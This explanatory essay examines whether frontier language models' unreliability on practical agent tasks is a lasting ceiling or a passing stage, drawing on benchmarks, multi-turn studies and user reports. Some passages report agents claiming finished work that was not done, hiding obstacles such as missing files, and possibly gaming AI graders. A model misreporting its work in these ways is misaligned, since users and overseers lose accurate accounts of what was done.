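# Is the unreliability of frontier language models in practical tasks a ceiling or a stage?

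## What would make the unreliability a ceiling, and what would make it a stage?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text, including computer code and commands to other software. Frontier models are the most capable language models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. Many people now use these models as agents, which act in repeated steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner, so users can give them a whole job and come back later for the result.

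In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that models can solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The article reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He released the proof on 20 November 2026. It takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same month, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) were testing 19 models on 100 everyday errands for *ShellBench*. The model with the best average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts.

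Some people think this unreliability is a ceiling, and others think it is a stage. Each word covers several different claims, and evidence against one claim may not count against the others.

### One job, from folder to report

A user might ask a language model to reconcile a folder of receipts with a spreadsheet of claimed expenses. The model cannot open the folder by itself, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. The harness sends the model the request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a short text naming a tool, such as the one that lists files. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to a growing record and sends the whole record back. In the next rounds the model calls up a receipt, extracts an amount and a date, finds the matching row and writes a correction into the spreadsheet. This continues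 for dozens or hundreds of rounds, until the model writes a final report for the user instead of requesting another tool.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 tasks, including a hard expense claim. The agent must find the right amount among cluttered receipts, trace the charge through an inbox and a bank account, react to an email that arrives mid-task, and notice an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. It can fail at any of these steps. Across the tasks, agents handled individual clicks and edits well, but they lost track of stated constraints, missed late information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks.

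An agent's report of its work can also be wrong. In one run from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent flagged a wrong date at step 124, tried to correct it, never checked the result, and at step 210 reported the date it had meant to enter. Because such reports can be wrong, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the outcome of a task from the agent's final message. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

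A checker, which can be a test, a program, a model or a person, must then decide whether the outcome is correct. How strict it is can change the measured success rate a good deal. One ShellBench task asks for a restaurant that suits a group, and for the names of the files that settle the budget and the timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed the full check, because 518 failed solely on naming the files.

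### Capability, reliability and two kinds of failure

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs, rewordings and small changes in circumstances, and how well it signals likely failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as independent of capability. Within a narrow range, a weaker model can therefore be more dependable than a strong but erratic one.

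Repeated runs make the difference visible. In this invented example, one agent tries three parts of the receipts job five times each.

| Task | Five runs | Success rate | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match clear receipts to their rows | pass, pass, pass, pass, pass | 100% | yes | yes |
| Convert and match foreign receipts | pass, fail, pass, pass, fail | 60% | yes | no |
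| Spot two receipts for the same dinner | fail, fail, fail, fail, fail | 0% | no | no |

The average success rate is 8 out of 15, or 53%. Two other measures pull apart from it. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share solved in every one of k attempts. Here pass@5 is 67% and pass^5 is 33%. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and showed how to estimate both measures when k is smaller than the number of runs. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs,

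$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. For the foreign receipts, there are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. Three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 0.9.

Failure on the foreign receipts is random, meaning that the same model sometimes completes the task when run again. Failure on the duplicated dinner is fixed, meaning that the model fails the task every time. An average doesn't show which kind a user faces. Another agent might pass three, three and two of its five runs on the same tasks and also average 53%, but its pass@5 would be 100% and its pass^5 zero. Running the task again can overcome a random failure, provided a checker can tell the good run from the bad one, but it doesn't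 help with a fixed failure.

Repeated failures don't always show a permanent limit. A model with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. A long run of failures may also be due to a faulty test. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task across many attempts, the task is usually broken.

Real agents show a mixture of occasional and repeated failures. ShellBench gave each combination of task, harness and effort setting three attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed all three in 48.8% of cases and at least one in 75.1%, so it never passed in about a quarter of cases. If every attempt had the same independent 62.5% chance of passing, that would have happened in only about 5% of cases. Roughly two-thirds of the failed attempts came from cases where the model failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to prove that it would always fail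 those cases, and some of the differences between attempts may come from the grading model, which disagreed with human graders on a tenth of individual decisions. Still, GPT-6 Astra's failures were far more concentrated in particular cases than they would be if every attempt were equally likely to fail.

### Three claims about a ceiling

The bluntest claim, the plateau claim, is that success rates on practical tasks will stop rising. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), published shortly before he joined Anthropic, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini suggested that training data, computing power or funding might run out, or that the design of the models might have a hard limit. He compared the present with the American space programme, which grew about fortyfold as a share of the federal budget in seven years, put people on the Moon, and then shrank. A plateau caused by a lack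 of funding would be real, but new funding could end it. A faulty test can also produce a false plateau, because improving a model cannot lift its score past the errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

According to the shortfall claim, success rates will keep rising but level off below what unsupervised use needs, which depends on the stakes. In *New Paper*, their essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They reject a straight-line projection, which would bring perfect reliability within three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 90%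 to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

This looks more like an argument that progress will be slow than that it will hit a ceiling. If each tenfold cut in the error rate took two years, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99.9% in four years and could keep improving. There would be a ceiling only if each cut took so much more effort than the last that progress stopped, or if no remedy worked on some share of the errors.

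The strongest claim is that the limit is built into language models themselves, so a different vendor, more training or a better harness would not remove it. Carlini tests such claims by asking whether anyone can state the law behind them. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the Moon, but he found no comparable law for language models, only a series of limits that people had proposed and models had then passed. He also admitted that he expected some fundamental obstacle, though he could not name it.

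A built-in limit on the model need not limit the whole agent. Claude may have made errors on the way to the Riemann proof, but the Lean checkers would have rejected any invalid step. If an outside program can catch the errors a weakness causes, the weakness can remain in the model permanently without harming the finished work. So a person can consistently accept the built-in limit and still regard the unreliability of agents as a stage.

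### Two claims about a stage

Optimists disagree about what will end the unreliability, and some expect scaling alone to do it. Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and training, including reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1 this way, by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it further on its correct answers. Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers during training, so "alone" has to mean that users need no special checks once the model is in use.

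Others expect scaling to succeed only if combined with better tools and checks. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent working on an expense claim from OSWorld 2.0 wrote two short programs, one to open emails by their exact subject and one to search the bank account, and read its entries back after making them. When the review page showed a date range that ran backwards, the agent traced this to how the application sorted dates and left the correct data alone. The SaaS-Bench agent that got a date wrong had skipped this kind of read-back. The two runs used different tasks and set-ups, so they illustrate the claim but don't test it.

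Rabanser and colleagues are fairly close to this camp, despite their doubts about the last fractions of a percent. They expect reliability to hold back deployment unless developers work on it separately from accuracy, and they leave open whether general methods or piecemeal effort will close the gap.

The predictions differ most over which tasks stay hard. A verifiable task is one whose success can be checked quickly and automatically, such as adding up a column of expenses. A judgement task, such as deciding whether a dinner counts as a business expense, has no clear, fast test, so an expert must assess it.

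| Claim | Success rates on a fixed set of tasks | Gap between capability and reliability | Tasks that stay hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Flatten well short of 100% | Stops changing | Much the same ones as now |
| Shortfall | Rise by less and less, towards a level below the bar | Narrows, then stays open | No special kind; occasional random failures on many tasks |
| Built-in limit | Rise on most tasks, stay low on some for every vendor's models | Persists wherever the weakness comes into play | A class that one can name, shared by all language models |
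| Scaling alone | Rise with each new model, even in an old harness | Closes without special work | None for long |
| Scaling with tools and checks | Rise most where harnesses and checkers improve | Closes for the whole agent, perhaps not for the bare model | Judgement tasks |

The shortfall claim and both stage claims predict years of rising scores. Their predictions differ only near the top of the scale, where reliability is hardest to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. A hundred tasks with three attempts each provide only 300 runs.

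### Why one session settles so little

A single case of an agent failing or succeeding is nearly as likely under one of the five claims as under another, because all five allow for agents in 2026 that sometimes fail at simple things and sometimes do astonishing ones. An agent that completes 99% of its jobs will still fail at 1,000 out of every 100,000, and any of those failures can give a user a long, exasperating session to describe. An agent that succeeds on only 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a presenter can choose to show a successful attempt.

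Carlini separates what models "can not" do from what they "currently do not" do. One success can refute a "can not", although a single failure is not enough to establish one. In March 2025 he thought that producing new knowledge might be the last barrier he could name for language models, and they passed it in 2026 with their results in mathematics. Even an impressive success, though, does not show how many attempts it took.

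Carlini also objects to judging any tool by its worst performance, since nobody faults a calculator for being a poor hammer. That advice is good for deciding what a model is useful for, but less helpful when no one will check the model's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Bad sessions are evidence about a model's reliability if the good ones are counted too.

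Carlini asks sceptics to commit in advance to a line that would change their minds, and optimists can do the same. For the receipts job, that would mean settling on the folders, the checker and the pass mark now, then running every new model many times, first in the old harness and then in a better one. If a new model in the old harness catches the duplicated dinner, which the invented agent missed five times out of five, that would be evidence for scaling alone. If models catch it only after someone adds a program that compares receipts, the improvement came from tools and checks. If every vendor's models keep missing it for years while people find it easy, the case for a built-in limit gets stronger.

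## Why do people end up arguing with a model, and why does arguing often fail?

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was their most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. A broader count of everyone who said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions came to 37%, and about four-fifths of those people had seen it for themselves. One employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong.

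In the same interviews, 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they most wanted from it. Both results come from active Claude users, who had found AI useful enough to keep using it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns. The 26.7% is the share of people who mentioned a worry, so it doesn't measure how often models fail.

### Jobs that went badly, and jobs that went well

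An anonymous open letter on Google's AI developer forum, *A Direct Challenge*, describes one of these arguments in detail. Its author wanted to learn how to call C code from Koka, a little-used programming language, and tried seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The author gave up on the first three attempts after spending hundreds of dollars. The fourth succeeded after several hours. One small part of that fourth attempt took seven rounds, in which the models wrote invalid syntax, confused two pointer types, and left out both the keyword that makes a function visible to other files and the line that links in the C file. Each time, the author worked out what was wrong and tried again.

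Another post on the same forum, *The sad reality of today's AI*, describes an automated workflow that its author had spent weeks trying to fix. The assistant, which the post doesn't name, announced at least four times in a row that it had solved the problem for good. Each fix failed in real use, and each time the assistant apologized, gave a new technical explanation and wrote another patch. One patch broke the system with a basic syntax error because the assistant dropped a special character when inserting the code.

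In March 2025, the founder of a start-up that used language models to find security holes in large codebases complained that recent models had barely improved its product, even as published benchmark scores kept climbing. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had improved the product at once, but the next two versions of Claude brought small gains and the other new models brought none that mattered. The company ran the new models through its own tests, which makes this better evidence than one bad session, but those models are now several generations old.

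People were still complaining in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, although some people liked it. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wants, a weakness he had thought models no longer had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

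Other people describe similar work that went smoothly. An American software engineer told Anthropic's interviewer that AI had helped cut a 173-day process to three days. A respondent in South Korea had built a video-editing program for people with hearing disabilities in three weeks, despite having no experience in the field.

Someone who has lost weeks to a bug has more reason to post on a forum than someone whose script ran first time. The interviews are biased the other way, because people who had given up on AI were unlikely to take part. We can't estimate from either source what share of jobs go wrong, but both help show how a job goes wrong. In both forum posts, the model answers confidently, the user reports a fault, and the next answer is wrong too. The posts don't establish the cause. The Koka letter attributes the errors to an architectural limit shared by the whole industry, but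 there is little public Koka code, so a lack of training data could explain many of them.

### The same request, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the trouble comes from the conversation itself by giving models the same requests whole and split across several messages. The 600 instructions came from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool commands, school maths, table captions and summaries. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, at most one piece at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The team tested 15 models and ran each version ten times, for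 a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Splitting the request across several messages lowered every model's score, by an average of 39%. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message. Scores fell even though the models had several chances in the split version, where one correct answer at any point counted as a success.

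The researchers then separated lost ability from added inconsistency. For each instruction they took the ten scores $S$, on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude, $A$, is close to the best the model can do on an instruction. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart.

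A model that averages 60 on ten tasks might always solve six of them and never solve the other four. Its failures would then be consistent, and $U$ would be zero. Or it might solve nine of the tasks six or seven times out of ten and never solve the last one. Most of its failures would then be random, and $U$ would average 90. The actual results look more like the second case. The models could still do most of the tasks, but success varied from one conversation to the next.

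A model's temperature controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Setting it to zero brought GPT-4o's unreliability down to 2.8 points for whole requests, but in split conversations unreliability stayed at about 30. One different word in an early reply can change everything after it.

Few real users reveal what they want in such tiny pieces, but when the researchers varied the number of pieces for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two were enough to cause the problem. In some ways the test was easier than real use, because the simulated users never lost patience and always supplied every necessary fact in the end.

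### How a wrong guess spreads

A careful assistant would ask for the numbers at the start of the snowball conversation, but models often go straight to an answer. A model that has been told about the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, but not about the melting, may answer three hours. The right answer is five, because after melting the boy gains only 12 an hour. In the programming and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Differences between the requests may explain some of that gap, but it fits the idea that early guesses do harm.

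When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was better at filling routine gaps from context and at asking a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. Mowshowitz's verdict on Astra's successor two months later suggests that such gains don't always carry over to the next release.

A model's wrong guess stays in the context, the record of the conversation that the model receives with every new message. Even after the user rejects the three-hour answer, the model can still draw on its reasoning for the next one. Laban and colleagues found that answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the whole request. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that the models were patching old drafts when they should have started afresh.

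Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested what happens without those earlier replies. They took about 3,000 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On pass-or-fail tasks, half of the failed conversations (303 of 595) now succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Averaged over all tasks and models, the gain was less than three points. Removing the replies helped a lot with tool commands but made results on code worse, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

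A single bad reply could make a conversation fail. The researchers also took 157 conversations, graded pass or fail, that had failed even though the model succeeded when given the whole request at once. They blanked out one reply at a time, and in 76 of the conversations, removing one particular reply turned the failure into a success. Some of those successes may have been luck, since a re-run can come out differently anyway. But in a check on 40 conversations with a small model, Qwen3-14B, edited re-runs still scored about eight points higher than unedited ones.

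The Koka letter describes a similar remedy, which its author found by trial and error. When the models kept repeating a mistake after a correction, the author rewrote the models' earlier replies so that they seemed to have been right all along.

A complaint like "It still doesn't work" shows that the last answer failed but not why, and an assistant that can't run the workflow has no other way to find out. An apology and a new patch make a plausible reply whether or not the patch is any good, which would explain the four false victories in the forum post. Pressure can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Laban and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which models did worse after someone challenged their answers. In Anthropic's interviews, 10.8% of people worried that AI is too agreeable.

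As the argument continues, the context gets longer and models make poorer use of it. In the summary task, where each message brought new documents, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest message and 8% were to documents from the second message. A model can easily lose a correction made halfway through a long exchange in the same way. The essay *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) warns that the usual remedies, in which software summarizes a long conversation or saves notes from it, may garble the data, drop something important, or preserve an early assumption that the model then struggles to question.

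A user's corrections exist only in the session's context and don't change the model, so the next conversation starts without them unless the user or a memory feature carries them over. This lack of lasting learning is one possible built-in limit.

### Newer models on similar tests

Li and colleagues also repeated the split-request test on newer models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, lost 19.3 points out of 100, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. The loss was almost a third smaller in the newer OpenAI model, but all five models still lost points. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original test, so comparing the newer models with that result would exaggerate the progress.

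Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, split factual questions into pieces and gave ten models a search system to find the several documents each question required. The average fall was smaller, at 11.7%, but unreliability still rose by 47%. Part of the loss came from the search rather than the model, because a question in pieces makes a poor search query.

The original test covered only details that arrive late. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added a simulated user who could also revise a detail, such as changing New York to Brooklyn, or switch to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant. On school maths, two late details lowered GPT 5.5's score only from 99% to 96%, while two task switches lowered it to 87.5%. In the 2025 study, which used the same source of problems but cut them into more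 pieces, GPT-4.1 had dropped from 92% to 71%.

The next table gives scores for the whole request, followed by scores for a conversation with two late details, two revisions and two switches.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98% → 82% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% → 83% | 77% → 61% | 53% → 50% | 80% → 62% |
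| GPT 5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |

The loss on software repair shrank from one OpenAI model to the next, while the loss on maths stayed about the same. GPT 5.1 scored zero partly because it often used up the test's limit of 100 tool calls per message before finishing. It spent nearly all of those calls looking through files. The software test has only 50 tasks, so GPT 5.5's drop of six points amounts to three tasks.

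Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret because follow-up questions may simply be more difficult than first ones. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' threads of questions, GPT-5's average mark fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-5 was much steadier in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether a personal assistant keeps using the right evidence from its history as the conversation changes. In 76 of 100 cases, it used the right evidence in all three states of the conversation. The performance of Claude 4.5 Haiku and five open models fell more.

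None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. In the models they did test, details given late have become much less of a problem on some tasks, but changing the task still causes trouble.

More training may fix much of the remaining problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) gave one copy of a small model the whole request and trained another copy, which received the request in pieces, to behave the same way. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that models have the ability but fail because they misread what the user intends. If the weakness were built into language models, extra training would probably not remove most of it. However, Chen and colleagues' models were far smaller than frontier models, and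 simulated conversations are much tidier than a three-week dispute over a broken workflow.

### Reports that the job is done

Some arguments start because the model reported that it had finished when it hadn't. For example, the SaaS-Bench agent gave the date it had meant to enter, and the model in the forum post announced success four times.

A model may also leave out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the unreported obstacles in a section titled "Blocker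 Deception".

An omission like this can lead to an argument about the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the year's sales, and the file for March is missing. The model adds up the other eleven months and doesn't mention the gap. The user complains that the total looks low, and the model rechecks its arithmetic or changes its method. Neither will help, because the user still doesn't know that the March file is missing.

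Training may encourage such reports. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If a grader reads the final message but not the files, a confident message will score well even when the work is incomplete.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Written instructions can't give a model a skill it lacks, so a fixed inability is unlikely, and in many of these cases the model could evidently have reported the obstacle. But the newer models did worse than their predecessor in these two tests, so honest reporting doesn't automatically improve with capability.

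### Starting again with one complete request

Laban and colleagues advise people to abandon a conversation that is going badly and start a new one, with all the necessary information in the first message. They tested whether repeating the request in the old conversation would work just as well, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on four of their tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
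|---|---|---|
| A new conversation with all the pieces in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time, then the full list as a last message | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece at a time, with each message repeating the earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |

In the first two rows, the model had the same full list when it gave its last answer. In the second row it also had the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. Repeating the request worked better than carrying on without repeating it, but starting a new conversation worked better still.

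GPT 5.5, a newer model, showed some of the same pattern. Its score on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75% when Tack and colleagues restated the user's full current request at every turn. It scored 80% when the whole request was in a single message.

A restart clears the wrong answers out of the context and puts the facts together in one place. It also gives the model another try at a task where its failures are random, which is useful if the user can recognise a good result. To save users from rewriting everything by hand, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to list everything the user has said in the old conversation, then taking that list to a new one. Reading the list first helps, because the model may have mixed its own assumptions in with the user's facts.

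Starting again has drawbacks besides the time it takes the user. People often work out what they want by seeing an answer that falls short, so they may need the first conversation before they can write a complete request. If an agent has already changed files or sent messages, a new conversation won't undo that, and the new agent may mistake the damaged files for the originals.

Restarting also won't fill a gap in the model's knowledge. The job behind the Koka letter succeeded only on the fourth attempt, when the author set out the topics in a fixed order, had the models write notes from the Koka documentation, and removed the errors from their replies along the way.

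## How often do the best models finish practical tasks?

Several research groups have tried to measure what share of jobs agents finish, which forum posts and interviews can't show. They gave agents jobs based on real requests and real work, then counted how many the agents finished. In 2026 the best systems finished between 16% and 62% of the jobs, depending on the test.

### Everyday errands

The tasks in ShellBench are close to what people ask of a personal assistant. The OpenClaw Foundation, the nonprofit behind the open-source harness OpenClaw, built the test with several partners. They started from about 10.5 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and developers built tasks around the common kinds. Each task has its own workspace of files such as emails, calendars, receipts, chat logs and outdated documents. Two people checked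 every workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept every finished task.

A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files. In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant where four friends can eat after work. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but the restaurant has since emailed that it is closed for a private party. Another has a free table, but at the wrong branch. One guest can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and the host must be back online by 8:45.

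Code tests grade ten of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the models being tested, grades the other 90. It checks the agent's files against 5 to 13 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) gives results for 12 models and five harnesses. Each model tried every task three times at each of three effort levels, which control how much it reasons. One model ran in only four of the harnesses, so there were 53,100 attempts in total. Another version of the study covers 19 models, and the result for the leader is the same.

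GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Two models were close behind: Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth with 58.7%. No other model reached 50%, and the cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, scored 18.8%. On average, the choice of harness made much less difference than the choice of model. More reasoning raised Astra's score slightly, from 60.1% at the lowest effort to 64.3% at the highest.

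These figures don't show what share of everyday requests the models can handle, because most of the tasks contain a deliberate complication, such as conflicting records or a phishing email. Reviewers also used trial runs by two of the models to help judge a task's difficulty before accepting it. The models would probably do better on a random sample of requests. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, adds that the researchers didn't test the AI companies' own consumer apps, which many people use.

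### Missing details and unsafe steps

Agents often failed because they left out information they had already found. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that omissions accounted for 51% of failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected what it needed. So in about 44% of all failures, the agent had found the information but not passed it on.

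On the restaurant task, most attempts failed only the requirement to name the files the decision was based on. The checker requires five: the group chat, the calendar, the receipts from earlier dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers.

Koc and colleagues measured how much such requirements lower the scores. Of the 90 tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol graded, 77 ask for the names of source files. When the researchers ignored those criteria, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When they also ignored the criteria about outdated information, it reached 74.7%. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. The missing details matter little for a dinner among four friends, but an accountant may reject an expense claim that doesn't identify the receipts.

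The checklists also include safety criteria, such as keeping private information out of a reply. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one of them. Astra had the lowest failure rate, at 9.4%. On one task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. On a different task, 79.5% failed to make sure that someone would collect a child from school.

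An agent could fail the school criterion just by not mentioning the pickup. The same was true of six of the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often on the tasks chosen for public release, so the safety rate partly measures incomplete answers. Still, of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, about a tenth failed a safety criterion, and a user who checked only for correctness would have accepted them.

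The checker makes mistakes too. When people reviewed 101 of its decisions on safety criteria, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. The 15.7% figure still isn't necessarily too high, because passes are so much more common than failures that even a small share of incorrect passes could cancel out the incorrect failures.

### What three attempts reveal

Given three attempts at each case, Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of cases (pass@3) and every time in 48.8% (pass^3). Rubio-Licht mistakenly describes these results as a score of 75% in one test that fell to 49% when the test was repeated two more times.

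If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, $p = 0.625$, a model would pass about 95% of tasks at least once in three attempts, or $1-(1-p)^3$, and about 24% all three times, or $p^3$.

The published figures also reveal how often it passed exactly once or exactly twice. Call those shares $a_1$ and $a_2$, in percent. Together they make up the difference between 75.1 and 48.8, and all the passes must add up to an average of 62.5% per attempt:

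$$a_1 + a_2 = 26.3, \qquad a_1 + 2a_2 + 3(48.8) = 3(62.5).$$

This gives $a_2 = 14.8$ and $a_1 = 11.5$.

| Passes in three attempts | If every attempt had the same chance | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |

In almost three-quarters of cases, Astra either passed all three times or failed all three times. If every case had the same chance of passing, most would have had a mix of passes and failures.

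The result of one attempt is therefore a good predictor of the next. Astra passes a fresh attempt at the same case about 86% of the time after a pass, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. A retry after a failure is thus much less likely to pass than the 62.5% average suggests.

The results fit a simple model in which Astra always passes 42% of cases, never passes 22%, and passes the other 36% a little over half the time. METR, a research group, found a similar pattern with GPT-5. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model should complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

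The 22% is only an estimate of fixed failures, and a failure that happens almost every time in one harness can be rare in another. In the Codex harness, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task solely because it didn't name the files. In OpenClaw, that happened in only one of nine attempts, so the model was clearly able to name them.

The share of random failures is also uncertain. When the researchers had the checker grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

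### Professional assignments

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer jobs. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the team, at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments include preparing a legal filing, building a financial model and designing a manufacturing part, and each would usually take a person hours to weeks. An agent passed only if it delivered a complete and correct product.

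The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 26.2% of tasks. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) put the models' scores below 25%, slightly too low for that system. On the hardest tasks, where an agent has to keep track of many steps over a long stretch of work, GPT-5.5 passed 8.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed none, and the average across systems was 2.6%. Spending more didn't guarantee success, as one set-up used $630 of computing power and passed only 2.9%.

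Newer models have done better. In July 2026 Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that runs the test, reported a pass rate of 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 152 tasks. Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders, lists 147 public tasks on its *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. The sets of tasks differ, so these figures show the improvement only roughly.

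The leaderboard also gives an average score, which includes credit for unfinished work. Opus 5.5 averaged 63.2 out of 100. If a full pass is worth 100, the assignments it failed earned about 40 points on average, so many of them must have been missing far more than a file name.

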